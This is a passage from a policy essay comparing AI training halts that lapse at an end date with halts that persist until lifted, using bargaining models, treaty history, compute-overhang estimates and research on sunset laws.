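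A persistence rule therefore protects A only while B would lose more than 3 by leaving. MIRI's requirement that a departing state give up its AI chips would increase that loss far more than Finke's four-month notice period would.

The figure of 5.5 may be too high, because under a persistence rule the halt continues while the two powers negotiate. A could offer B a payment of just 1, which would make staying as good as leaving. B can get more only if it convinces A that it will leave anyway. The obvious way to do that is to give notice of withdrawal, which sets a date on which B will be free to leave. Notice gives B much of the leverage it would have under a lapse rule, on a date that B chooses.

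### Who makes the final offer

An equal split is only a convenient assumption. If one power could make the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the payments would be very different.

| Rule and B's position | A makes the final offer | Equal split | B makes the final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse, B values the end at 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Lapse, B values the end at 7 | 3 | 6.5 | 10 |
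| Persistence, B values the end at 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistence, B values the end at 7, leaving costs 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Persistence, B values the end at 7, leaving costs 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a lapse rule, controlling the text is a large advantage. If B values the end of the halt at 3, A pays nothing when it makes the final offer and up to 10 when B makes it. Under a persistence rule with a costly exit, it doesn't matter who drafts the proposal, because A can refuse it.

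To secure a renewal, A may also have to accept a looser halt. Suppose A wants a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations per training run but considers any ceiling up to 10²⁶ better than none. If B controls the final text under a lapse rule, it can propose 10²⁶, and A will accept a ceiling a hundred times higher than it wants. A halt could be renewed every time and still lose most of its effect through such concessions. Under a persistence rule, A can reject B's proposal and keep the old ceiling.

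### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the powers can pay each other. They keep the halt in every case above because together they value it at 14 and its end at no more than 7. The default affects only how much they pay. Without payments, the default can determine whether the halt survives. If B values the end at 7, the halt ends under a lapse rule. Under a persistence rule, it survives if leaving reduces that value by 4, but not if leaving reduces it by 2.

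A could find it difficult to compensate B for renewing. B might want advanced chips or access to A's best models, but supplying them could shorten B's breakout time and make the halt less safe for A. A might also promise benefits and fail to deliver them once B had renewed, as the nuclear powers did with some of the promises they made in 1995. B could ask for the benefits in advance, but A would then need some assurance that B would renew.

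Each power also has to know the other's preferences, just as Romer and Rosenthal assume that the board knows the voters' preferences. If B values the end of the halt at 3 but convinces A that it values it at 7, its payment rises from 4.5 to 6.5, so B has reason to exaggerate. A may expect this and dismiss the claim even when it is true. If A then makes a final offer of 2, a B that does value the end at 7 will refuse, because accepting would leave it with only 6. The halt would end even though both could have gained from keeping it.

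The model also leaves out B's other relations with A, which may restrain B, as they seem to have restrained Hungary over the EU's sanctions on Russia. If B can train a forbidden AI model without A noticing, it could also do that while remaining a party and keeping the benefits of membership. What it would lose by formally leaving would then not deter it.

### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

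Under a fixed term, the two powers would repeat this bargain for each new term, but repetition alone wouldn't make A give up more in total. If the values in the example cover ten years and the treaty has two five-year terms, each term is worth half as much to both powers, and B extracts 2.25 in each.

But each negotiation is another chance to fail. Suppose each renewal has a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the others. A 20-year halt with five-year terms needs three renewals, and has a 73 percent chance of getting them all. With two-year terms it needs nine, and the chance falls to 39 percent.

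Under a persistence rule, whatever the parties agree today becomes their fallback next time, so they may reject a change they like because they might not be able to reverse it. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, analyse a game in which two players repeatedly choose between two policies while events change their preferences. The existing policy continues unless both vote to replace it. In their example, every party would like more public spending during a recession, but fiscal conservatives may still vote against it because they expect their opponents to block cuts when the economy recovers.

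The same could happen with a halt. Suppose that after a serious accident B would gain 1 from halting for a year, but it expects calmer conditions the following year, when it would lose 3 from the halt and A would refuse to lift it. B would then refuse to join under a persistence rule, even though both powers want a halt in the first year, but would join under a lapse rule with a one-year term.

A has a similar reason not to lift a halt already in force. A might gain from a year of training under good safety conditions, but it will prefer to keep the halt if B would refuse to restore it after a new accident.

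These fears reinforce each other, because more strategic voting makes disagreement more likely, which makes the default more important and gives both players more reason to vote strategically. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's numerical examples, the players' immediate preferences agree 64 percent of the time, yet as the players give more weight to the future, they approach complete gridlock, in which policy no longer responds to events. In the paper's 2016 published version, Dziuda and Loeper stress that this can happen even between players with very similar preferences, if they are patient enough.

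Patience makes agreement harder here, although it is usually an advantage in diplomacy. Dziuda and Loeper also find that players vote more strategically when they expect current conditions to be short-lived. A government that saw an accident as a passing scare would be especially reluctant to accept an open-ended halt in response.

Requiring a larger majority makes the problem worse. In the 20-state example, the states ranked 7th and 14th are decisive, since a change in either direction needs one of them. Raising the threshold from 14 votes to 16 makes the 5th and 16th decisive instead. Their views are further apart, so each has more reason to fear a default that favours the other. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) finds the same pattern in lawmaking and adds that a more volatile environment also drives the sides apart. This second finding is relevant to a halt because frontier AI is highly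 volatile.

### Is a fixed default better?

Dziuda and Loeper see *sunset clauses*, which are lapse rules for laws, as a remedy. Each negotiation starts from the same default, so nobody has to worry that today's vote will weaken their position next time. They show that, under fairly mild conditions, a suitable fixed default gives the players more total benefit over a long series of decisions than a default that changes with each decision.

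This result does not clearly support a lapse rule, because the theorem guarantees only that one of the two policies would work better as a fixed default, and that policy might be the halt. In that case, the parties could permit training for a limited time, after which the halt would return automatically unless they extended the permission. Dziuda and Loeper also construct an exception, in which a changing default does better because it leads players to give way on matters that the other side cares about more.

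Players aren't expected to choose the fixed default every time. A power that can get an open-ended halt without offering an end date will refuse to offer one, but it will accept an end date if its rival would otherwise reject the halt. This resembles the compromise that gave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty an initial term of 25 years.

In other models, letting agreements lapse has a cost. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compares spending that stops unless two parties renew it with spending that continues until both agree to change it. In each period, a randomly chosen party makes the proposal. If spending stops by default, its level changes with whoever makes the proposal. The parties may stay at a level that suits neither after conditions change if spending continues by default.

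The table of payments above shows how the first of these problems could affect a halt. If the powers drew lots before each renewal for the right to make the final offer, and B valued the end of the halt at 3, A would pay nothing in some rounds and 10 in others. Under a persistence rule, A would never pay anything.

An earlier paper by three of the same economists, *Mandatory Versus Discretionary Spending* (2014), finds that programmes that continue by default are better for both parties when the parties are patient, power changes hands often and their views are not far apart. Patience favours a persistence rule in this model but leads to gridlock in Dziuda and Loeper's. The 2014 model assumes stable conditions, so the main danger is a change in who holds power. Changing conditions seem the larger concern for AI, which counts in favour of Dziuda and Loeper's result.

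Bowen and colleagues also find that a rule tying spending to changing conditions can avoid both problems. The first proposer chooses an efficient rule, and later proposers keep it because any change that benefited them would make the other party worse off. For a halt, such a rule would need a measure of AI risk that both powers accepted, and nobody has produced one yet.

In these models, the players can correct a bad decision in the next period. But a halt that lapsed for a year might allow a developer to train a dangerous model, and no later vote could undo that. Dziuda and Loeper leave for later work the case where decisions change future conditions. Because a lapse could have irreversible effects, A's reluctance to lift the halt is more reasonable than it looks in their game.

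### The leading power and its closest rival

The leading AI power looks at first like B. It has the best models and probably the most chips, so it could be the first to train a better model if the halt ended. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up this lead, so the United States would lose something in a halt that other countries would not. In September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails to AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. A government with that priority would strongly want a halt to end and could demand a lot in return for renewing it.

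But A could also be the leading state. Its government might fear losing control of its own systems, or believe that a race would leave its companies too little time for safety. Finke assumes the leading state is the one most interested in addressing the risks. On that assumption, the United States would have the most to lose if the halt ended, and would offer China something in return for renewing it.

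The follower's position is just as uncertain. If it expects to lose a race, it has reason to want the halt to continue, because the halt protects it from a rival with much more powerful AI. It can also use the halt to catch up, since a ceiling on computation lets it train models as large as the leader's. If it builds more chip factories and hires more researchers during the halt, it will be better prepared for the halt to end at the next renewal than it was at the start.

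The two powers can therefore swap roles. Suppose the follower starts as A and pays the leader 4.5 to renew. Five years later, the follower has caught up and values the halt at 6 and its end at 5. The leader now fears a close race and values the halt at 9 and its end at 1. Under a lapse rule, the leader would lose 8 if the talks failed, while the follower would lose only 1. The leader therefore pays the follower 3.5. Under a persistence rule, neither pays, since both still prefer the halt to leaving.

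The two powers could also swap positions after a serious accident, a change of government, or a breakthrough in training methods that one side kept secret. A power that expects its fallback to improve relative to its rival's has reason to ask for an end date, and one that expects to fall behind has reason to want the halt to continue. Neither can be sure which position it will be in, so a leader that insists on an end date to win concessions might later have to make them.

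If both powers wanted the halt equally, the default would make little difference, because they would renew the halt without any payment. It would also make little difference if both preferred to end the halt. If each valued the halt at 4 and its end at 7, for example, they would let it lapse or agree to lift it. This second case may be closer to the present position, given Trump's reluctance and the insistence of senior Chinese AI figures that development comes first. Two governments with those values would not have agreed to a halt at all, so the bargaining described here assumes that at least one of them has changed its mind.

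### States that supply chips

Very few countries can make the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to produce them. Taiwan manufactures most of the chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest circuits. These countries may have little chance of winning an AI race, but they can affect what a larger power would gain by leaving a halt.

Under a persistence rule, that influence could be decisive. In the earlier case, B values the end of the halt at 7 and would lose 2 by leaving, so it can extract 5.5. If the chip-supplying states promised to stop deliveries to any country that left, and this raised B's loss from leaving to 4, B would extract nothing. The promise would leave A 5.5 better off and B 5.5 worse off, so both would have reason to seek the suppliers' support.

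A chip cut-off would matter less under a lapse rule. If the suppliers announced that they would restrict chip sales after the halt expired, and the end of the halt was then worth 5 to B instead of 7, B's payment would fall only from 6.5 to 5.5. The suppliers would also have a weaker argument for restricting sales, since B would not have broken or left any treaty.

Existing chip stocks limit this influence. A power with enough chips for one large training run can start it without new deliveries, so suppliers could affect only what it did next. Taiwan also depends on the United States for its security, so it could hardly punish an American withdrawal. Chipmakers would lose sales under a strict halt, and their governments might therefore want it to end.

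Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the United States and China on the council that runs their agreement. A seat with a veto would make such a state a third indispensable party. Suppose it values the halt and its end equally, at 1. Under a lapse rule, the three would share the gain of 11 equally, at about 3.67 each. A would pay about 6.33 in total instead of 4.5. The new member would receive about 3.67 and B about 2.67, because the new member, unlike B, would lose nothing if the halt ended.

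More vetoes therefore increase the total concessions needed for renewal and reduce what B can obtain. Under a persistence rule, the new member would extract nothing for keeping the halt. But lifting the halt would also require its consent, so it could demand concessions if the other two ever wanted to resume training. Scher and colleagues prefer to limit how many parties must consent to changes, to keep the agreement flexible.

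### States without frontier AI

States without frontier AI can't resume frontier training themselves, so most of their leverage comes from votes. If the treaty counts those votes, seven of the 20 states in the first example can block a decision. Under a lapse rule, seven such states could end the halt by blocking an extension, but their threat to do so would be weak if they feared what the leading powers would then build.

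The same seven states have a more credible position under a persistence rule. If they want the halt to continue, voting against lifting it gets them the result they prefer. They could then offer to support a higher ceiling in return for inspections or a share of the benefits. The leading powers could respond by leaving together, so the blocking states' influence would again depend on how much those powers would lose by leaving.

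States without frontier AI would not all have the same interests, so it would be a mistake to treat them as one group, the way some descriptions of the NPT treat its members without nuclear weapons. States that mainly want cheaper and better AI might gain from an end to the halt even if other countries did the training, and a lapse rule would make their threat to vote against renewal believable.

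A treaty can also give a state influence by making the end of the halt depend on that state's participation. One option Finke considers would end the halt only after governments had created a joint global AI project. If the project had to include a particular state, that state could keep the halt in force by staying out, even if the treaty gave it no veto.

States with growing computing power could gain leverage during a long halt, because their refusal to take part could make it pointless for the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They suggest offering states security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join, and using sanctions where those offers are not enough. Under a lapse rule, a state with growing computing power could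 ask for better terms at each renewal. Under a persistence rule with a costly exit, its best chance to bargain would come before it joined.

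## What do states and companies do as an end date approaches?

Under a lapse rule, everyone knows from the start when large training runs could become legal again. Companies can order chips and plan runs for that date. Governments can use the years before then to strengthen their position for the renewal talks, or to reduce what they would lose if the talks failed. These preparations change how much the parties want a renewal, which affects whether the halt survives.

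### Preparing to resume

Finke warns that developers confident the halt will lapse could use the time before expiry to prepare for a larger effort afterwards. The parties might then have to widen the restrictions to cover these preparations, which would make the halt harder to enforce. A training run above the ceiling is a clear violation, but preparations are harder to identify because a data centre can serve customers until the halt ends and start training the next day.

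A company can expect to profit from preparing for the halt to lapse even if it isn't certain that it will. Suppose it can spend $1 billion on equipment that will earn $2 billion if large training runs become legal within five years, and nothing otherwise. If the halt has four years left, the company can expect a profit as long as it thinks a lapse is more likely than not. If the halt instead has no end date and the parties have a one in ten chance of lifting it each year, the chance that they lift it within five years is 41 percent, and the purchase loses money on average. Chips that also earn money by running existing models are a safer purchase under either rule, and companies would accumulate some capacity anyway.

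Finke also expects the end date to become a "coordination point" for groups that want to influence the renewal decision. A company that has already bought its equipment has a strong reason to lobby against renewal, and its rivals may prepare too if they think the lobbying will work. Supporters of the halt would also know when to campaign, but they may not have billions of dollars at stake.

Past limits don't show that an end date always sets off a rush. The Soviet Union secretly prepared its 1961 nuclear tests when the moratorium no longer had an end date, and no visible build-up followed New START's expiry.

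### Climate models of treaty length

The most relevant formal work is about climate treaties. *Climate Contracts* (Harstad, 2012) models countries that repeatedly decide how much to emit and how much to invest in green technology, such as wind power. A treaty in the model can limit emissions but not investment, because governments cannot easily check each other's research and spending. The technology lets a country emit less for the same energy use, and some of it lasts into the next treaty period.

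As a climate agreement's end date approaches, countries face what economists call a *hold-up problem*. A country that has invested heavily in clean energy can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to make the deepest cuts in the next negotiation. Countries foresee this and invest less as the talks approach. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions argued that countries like Denmark had an advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

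Suppose a wind turbine costs 100 and will still be worth 80 in the next period. A country that builds it in the middle of a long treaty counts the full 80, so its net cost is 20. Just before a new negotiation among ten countries, it expects to keep only a tenth of that value, or 8, because the bargain will spread the rest among the others. Its net cost is then 92, so it builds far fewer turbines. In Harstad's notation, the net cost rises from (1 − δq)k to (1 − δq/n)k, where k is the price, q is the share of the technology that survives, δ is the weight the country gives to the next period, and n is the number of countries.

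In a climate treaty that covers several periods, countries invest efficiently in green technology until the last period, when they invest too little. A series of short treaties can leave them worse off than no treaty, especially if there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting. One remedy is a longer treaty. Another is to make the emission limits stricter towards the end, because strict limits make green technology more valuable.

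The main argument against a very long term is that nobody knows what the limits should be decades from now. In the model, the best term is shorter when uncertainty is greater and longer when the hold-up problem is more severe.

But Harstad does not think countries should let a treaty expire in order to update it. His 2013 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Treaty Design and Duration*, argues that if the old treaty has expired, failed talks leave countries with no treaty, and those with good green technology bargain from weakness. These countries bargain from strength while the old treaty remains in force, because they can live with it comfortably. *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (Harstad 2010), an earlier version of the climate model, draws a comparison with trade agreements, which usually last a long time but which governments can renegotiate or expand.

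*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models countries that also choose whether to join a treaty and how long it should last. In a standard version of this kind of model, at most three countries join, because each would rather benefit from the others' emissions cuts than make its own. The paper finds that many more may join if the treaty does not cover green investment. When an expected member stays out, the others may sign only a short treaty in the hope that the absent country will join the next one. The short treaty discourages green investment and leads to higher emissions, which also harm the absent country. If every expected member joins, they sign a long treaty and avoid this harm.

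The effect can be large, but it depends on the cost of the technology. Suppose countries value the next period at 90 percent of the present one, and the cost of adding green technology rises as fast as the cost of using less energy. Harstad's 2024 chapter gives formulas by which up to 21 countries can then join. If the cost of technology rises twice as fast, the maximum is four. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) find that if countries can quickly build a cheap enough technology, the hold-up problem stops mattering and the large coalition is no longer possible.

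### Chips are not wind turbines

Chips and better training methods make the training that a halt restricts more rewarding, much as drilling equipment, which Harstad calls "brown technology", increases the temptation to emit. Green technology instead replaces the activity that a climate treaty restricts. A state that expects hard bargaining over renewal therefore has a reason to invest more in chips and training methods before the end date, whereas in the climate model it would invest less in green technology.

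In the earlier example of two powers, A valued the halt at 10 and its end at 0, while B valued the halt at 4 and its end at 3. Under a lapse rule with equal bargaining power, A paid B 4.5 to renew. If B could raise the value it places on the end from 3 to 7 by spending 1 on chips, the payment would rise to 6.5. B would gain 1 overall, even though the halt would continue and B would never use the chips for a forbidden training run.

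A can respond by preparing too. If it spends 1 and raises its value for the end of the halt from 0 to 4, the payment falls back to 4.5. Both powers have then paid for preparations that cancel out. They have also reduced their joint gain from renewing the halt from 11 to 3, so a smaller misjudgement in the talks could end the halt.

The original hold-up problem may still apply to investments that make a halt easier to live with, such as products built on existing AI models. Suppose such an investment would raise the value of the halt to B from 4 to 6. Under a lapse rule, B would then have more to lose if the talks failed, so A's payment would fall from 4.5 to 3.5. B would keep only 1 of the 2 it gained, so it would not invest if doing so cost 1.5. Under a persistence rule with a costly exit, B would keep the full 2, and buying more chips would gain it nothing in the talks. Harstad's preference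 for keeping the old treaty in force during negotiations therefore applies to AI better than the prediction that investment falls before expiry.

Harstad, Lancia and Russo's *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements* gives a separate reason to limit chips. It studies agreements that countries must want to keep because nobody can force them to. When countries are not patient enough to keep the ideal agreement, the best one they would keep requires them to invest more in green technology, and less in brown technology, than would otherwise be ideal. In an AI halt, having fewer chips would similarly make a forbidden training run less tempting.

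The advice to tighten limits towards the end is harder to apply to AI training. A lower ceiling on computation makes efficient training methods more valuable, and these methods help developers reach dangerous capabilities without exceeding the ceiling. Strict emission limits similarly make wind power more valuable, but wind power reduces the harm that a climate treaty addresses.

The result about participation may not hold for AI either. If only a few states signed a short halt, a state outside it would face rivals preparing to resume training on a known date. This might persuade it to join, or to train faster while the others waited. Harstad's brief recommends short commitments when few countries take part, which is riskier if members can use the short term to prepare.

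### What could build up in five years

Suppose a halt lasts five years and limits only the size of training runs. Training methods keep improving, so each year developers need a third as much computation as the year before for the same result. Each party's computing capacity also grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, because parties can still buy chips to run existing models.

After five years, the training methods are 3⁵, or 243, times as efficient, and computing capacity is 2.5⁵, or about 98, times as large. When the ceiling disappears, a developer using all this capacity can train a model that would have taken about 24,000 times as long with its old chips and methods.

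The threefold rate matches the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, but the 2.5-fold rate is only illustrative. Neither is a forecast, and small changes in either rate make a large difference over five years. If capacity doubled each year instead of growing 2.5-fold, the combined gain would be about 7,800-fold. Efficiency might also improve more slowly during a halt, because researchers could not test new methods in the largest training runs.

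The gain falls much further if the halt also covers research or chips. In the table, limits on research are assumed to reduce efficiency growth to a factor of 1.5 a year, and limits on chips are assumed to freeze each party's capacity. The table also includes a simple estimate of breakout time, which is how long a party would need to reach the forbidden capability. At the start of the halt, this is 27 months, made up of 24 months of training on all the party's chips and three months of other work, such as preparing data and testing. The other work does not get faster.

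| What the halt covers | Efficiency growth per year | Capacity growth per year | Combined gain after five years | Breakout time at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 3 times | 2.5 times | About 24,000-fold | About 3 months |
| Training and research | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | About 740-fold | About 3 months |
| Training and chips | 3 times | None | 243-fold | About 3 months |
| Training, research and chips | 1.5 times | None | About 8-fold | About 6 months |

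Breakout time is almost the same in the first three cases because training takes at most three days. Adding limits on only research or only chips therefore gives other states little extra warning. But the limits do affect how far a developer could exceed the forbidden capability in those three months, since a 24,000-fold gain would allow much more than a 243-fold one. With all three limits, training still takes a little over three months, so breakout takes about six.

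Even six months is less than a quarter of the original 27. Other states might have trouble responding in time, because even the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and Finke puts the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one at 12 months. A state that had kept its computing capacity small could therefore still be building when a better-prepared rival finished training. Any state that wanted to avoid that position would have a reason to acquire more chips before the halt expired.

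The form of the restriction determines when the gains appear. If the halt sets a ceiling on computation and allows training below it, developers can use better methods throughout the five years. By the end, models trained at the ceiling perform as if they had used 243 times as much computation, and only the 98-fold growth in capacity remains to be released at expiry. Any party that could already exceed the ceiling on the first day would also regain that initial margin at expiry. If the halt instead bans all training of advanced models, the full 24,000-fold gain could arrive at once.

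A sudden release of accumulated progress could be harmful even if no developer lost control of its system. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, worries that such an "overhang" could harm a society that has not adapted to it. A ceiling that allows gradual improvement would reduce the overhang but also allow more dangerous models during the halt.

### Cheating before the last day

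An end date can also weaken compliance before it arrives. In a simple model of repeated cooperation, Harstad assumes that all countries abandon an agreement once any of them breaks it, so a country that cheats gains now but loses the benefits of future cooperation. Under the most efficient agreement in this model, countries comply only if they value the next period at least half as much as the present one. Countries have no future cooperation to lose on the last day of a treaty that nobody expects to be renewed.

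Suppose a state gains 1 unit of benefit from each year that a halt holds and would gain 3 from a secret training run that ended it. The state would gain more by complying if four years remained, but more by cheating if only two did. If every state expects the others to cheat once fewer than three years remain, each can expect a five-year halt to hold for only two years, and so would gain more by cheating from the first day.

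The prospect of renewal can prevent this collapse. If each five-year term has the same chance of being followed by another, a state would have future cooperation to lose even on the last day of a term. It would comply as long as it put the chance of each renewal above 37.5 percent, the point at which it expects three more years of the halt on average. A lapse rule is therefore most fragile when the parties already doubt that the halt will continue, which is also when companies prepare to resume.

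States may also want to avoid a race because they consider the race itself dangerous. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush may rush too. If it expects restraint, it may prefer restraint even when no agreement binds either country, so an end date need not make the halt collapse. This reasoning fails if one government doubts the danger and would rush whatever its rival did.

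As an end date approaches, visible preparations for a lapse are dangerous because they change what rivals expect. A government might stockpile chips only as insurance, but a rival could reasonably see the stockpile as evidence that the government intends to resume training. Secret preparations would avoid that signal but would cause more alarm if the rival discovered them.

### How an unlimited halt erodes

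Training methods would keep improving even if the halt had no end date. At the threefold annual rate, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years to remain equally strict. By then, a run like the one that produced GPT-6 Astra would need about 400 of the same chips instead of an estimated 100,000, and inspectors would find 400 chips much harder to detect.

Under a persistence rule, the existing ceiling stays in place if the parties cannot agree to lower it. A halt could therefore continue legally for decades while restricting less and less as training methods become more efficient. Limits on research would slow these gains, but even if efficiency grew 1.5 times a year, training methods would be about 58 times as efficient after ten years. A renewal conference would at least give supporters an occasion to demand a lower ceiling, although opponents could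 demand a higher one.

Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades. Many actors might be able to develop dangerous AI, members could pull out after a change of leadership, and inspectors would struggle to verify limits on research into algorithms. He also thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause followed by the same race as before. He prefers restrictions that continue to apply at each new level of capability, with conditions for moving on that can realistically be met.

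An unlimited halt may also lead a dissatisfied government to cheat or leave earlier than it would under a fixed term. Suppose a government loses 1 unit a year under a halt and would lose 4 through sanctions if it broke it. If the halt will certainly end in two years, the government loses only 2 by waiting, so it complies. If it expects the halt to last ten years or more, it expects to lose at least 10 by waiting, so breaking the halt is the smaller loss. The same government might accept an unlimited halt if it believed that the parties would lift it once AI became safe enough, so its trust in the lifting procedure matters as much as the lack of an end date.

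The best time to leave also depends on whether the halt lets training capacity grow. If it does, a government that is unsure about staying can wait, because leaving becomes easier each year. Under the hardwired pause, chips capable of training become scarcer over time, so a government that expects to want to leave one day would do better to leave early, while it still has enough old chips to train a frontier model.

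## What speaks for a halt that lapses, and what for one that lasts until lifted?

If the parties to a halt cannot agree on its future, a lapse rule could let training resume while it is still dangerous, whereas a persistence rule could keep the halt in force after the danger has passed. Most arguments about the two rules concern how likely or how harmful these mistakes are, though some concern whether states would sign at all.

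### Would more states join a short halt?

A government gives up less by signing for five years than by signing permanently, so a short term should make it more willing to join. Finke adds that governments probably revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on most subjects, and will therefore want a plausible way out. The NPT fits this argument, since Italy and West Germany opposed an unlimited treaty but accepted 25 years.

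American research on sunset clauses is less encouraging. *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) studied bills in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Legislators may add a sunset because a bill is in trouble, which would bias a simple comparison of bills with and without one. To avoid this, the study used the number of children a legislator had as a source of chance variation in the decision to add a sunset. It estimated the average effect of a sunset on a bill's chance of passing at 60 percent, but at only about 20 percent for the bills that actually contained one. The method assumes that family size affects a bill's chances only through the sunset clause, which is hard to verify.

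In one experiment, adding a sunset clause to proposed laws did not raise support for them overall. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (2022), Underhill and Ayres asked 1,639 American adults about laws on drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans. The laws had either no sunset, a sunset in 2025, or a sunset that depended on an evaluation. Sunsets made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. If governments behaved similarly, an end date might win over states that were already inclined to compromise without persuading the real objectors. But the comparison is weak, because the participants were ordinary citizens with no rival to worry about.

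A short halt is also worth less to the states that want one. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) gives the value of a permanent law as v/(1 − δ), where v is its yearly benefit and people value each year at a fraction δ of the one before. With δ at 0.9, a permanent halt is worth ten years of benefit and a five-year halt about 4.1. If the five-year halt were never renewed, states would have to be about 2.4 times as likely to adopt it as a permanent one for it to be the better proposal. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance of success, the five-year halt would be worth about 8.7, and states would need to be only 14 percent more likely to adopt it.

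The case for a short term depends heavily on the halt being renewed. It also assumes that each year of a halt is equally useful, but a halt that ends before researchers know how to control more capable systems might only postpone a disaster.

### What could the parties learn before the end date?

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) offers the best-known explanation of why states choose limited terms. In its model, states expect to gain from cooperating but learn only through experience how the agreement divides the gains. A limited term lets them renegotiate once they know, so it is more attractive when they are more uncertain at the start.

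Suppose a halt brings two powers a combined benefit of 10 a year. Each expects to get 5, but one may end up with 8 and the other with 2. Under a permanent treaty, the unlucky power either puts up with 2 indefinitely or leaves. Under a five-year term, it gets 2 for at most five years and can then bargain for a better share, so a cautious government might sign only the five-year treaty.

Parties find it harder to learn what an agreement has done when there is a lot of "noise", Koremenos's term for variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. If elections, trade disputes and unrelated inventions also change each power's results from year to year, five years may not be enough to show the halt's effects. Renegotiation then takes time and effort without correcting much, so a limited term is less valuable.

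Koremenos uses the NPT as the main case and finds that its parties faced this kind of uncertainty and chose the solution the model predicts. Some parties, such as Switzerland, also worried about the speed of technological change, which is at least as great a concern with AI.

The 1995 conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly supports the hope that parties will correct a treaty's terms when they meet to extend it. Some early opponents of a permanent treaty had clearly changed their minds by then, but the conference could decide only how long the treaty lasted, so its unequal obligations did not change.

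A halt would also prevent its parties from gathering some of the evidence they most need. After five years, they would know what they had given up and whether inspectors could detect violations, but much less about the safety of larger training runs, because nobody would have been allowed to carry them out. If no disaster had occurred, supporters could credit the halt, and opponents could say there had never been any danger. Research on existing models might narrow the disagreement, but governments could do that research under either kind of halt.

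Learning who benefits from an agreement can even end it. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models a deal that favours one of two parties, though neither knows at first which. Either can quit at any time, which ends the deal for both, and each stays until it is sufficiently convinced that the deal favours the other. The deal can therefore end earlier or later than would be best for the two together. Vague terms slow the learning and make the deal last longer, while clear precedents can end it sooner.

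Koremenos assumes that the parties use what they learn to share the gains more fairly. In the later model, the disappointed party leaves. The outcome in a halt would depend on whether the power that was doing well could and would compensate the other. A halt that lasts until lifted and is hard to leave makes departure less likely, but it also gives the favoured power less reason to offer compensation.

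### Do end dates make lawmakers think again?

Sunset clauses in American law go back to the Constitution, which limits military funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that this limit would oblige Congress "to deliberate upon the propriety of keeping a military force on foot" and would alert the public if the majority wanted too large an army. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously right, because legislators may examine a renewal less carefully than a permanent law. Congress has kept funding a standing army for more than two centuries.

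Gersen nevertheless recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks. Lawmakers often act on such risks when they know little and the public is frightened. At the end of the term, they can decide again with more information and perhaps less fear. Gersen's main example is the legislation that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By the same reasoning, governments that agreed a halt in the weeks after a serious AI accident should give it a short first term. Gersen accepts that a permanent law does better when the original decision was correct, but governments acting so soon after an accident would not know whether theirs was.

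The American record shows that end dates force decisions. Congress argued intensely over the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, extended them briefly in late 2005, and renewed most of them in March 2006. It let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. It renewed the law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, several times before letting it lapse.

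It is less clear that lawmakers reconsidered these policies with an open mind. From 1976, about half the American states adopted laws that would close regulatory agencies unless the legislature renewed them. Enthusiasm faded quickly because agencies and committees had to do a lot of work to prepare for the reviews, and the benefit was uncertain. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's complaint that the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway.

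Kysar (2011) disputes Gersen's case, arguing that sunsets do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Jason Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* suggests one reason. When a temporary law expires, an older permanent policy usually returns. In Oh's model, renewal depends on whether key legislators find that older policy acceptable, not on the temporary policy. A legislator may think the temporary law is poor and still vote to renew it because the older policy seems worse.

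A renewal vote on a halt could work the same way. Governments that feared unrestricted training would renew the halt even if its ceiling was badly chosen or its inspections were weak, while those that did not would let it lapse even if it had worked as planned. Either way, the end date would do little to improve the terms.

Some recent research on the states is more favourable to sunset laws. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a study by its own staff member Ryan Quandt, which follows the states from 1963 to 2022 and separates three kinds of sunset law. The Archbridge Institute's *the economic effects of sunset laws* concludes that such laws seem to bring meaningful gains when the threat of expiry is credible, and advises against automatic extensions. Its estimates include a gain of roughly $3,000 per person in Tennessee. But economic gains from removing regulations are a poor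 guide to whether a halt should lapse, because a state that repeals the wrong regulation can adopt it again.

Lawmakers can also use an end date to make a commitment look smaller than they expect it to be. Underhill and Ayres report that the American tax cuts of 2017 were projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, compared with $2.2 trillion if none of the cuts had expired. A budget watchdog objected that Congress would probably renew them, and in July 2025 Congress made most of the expiring income tax cuts permanent. A government could similarly tell voters that a halt will last five years while planning to renew it for decades.

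### Who has to make the case?

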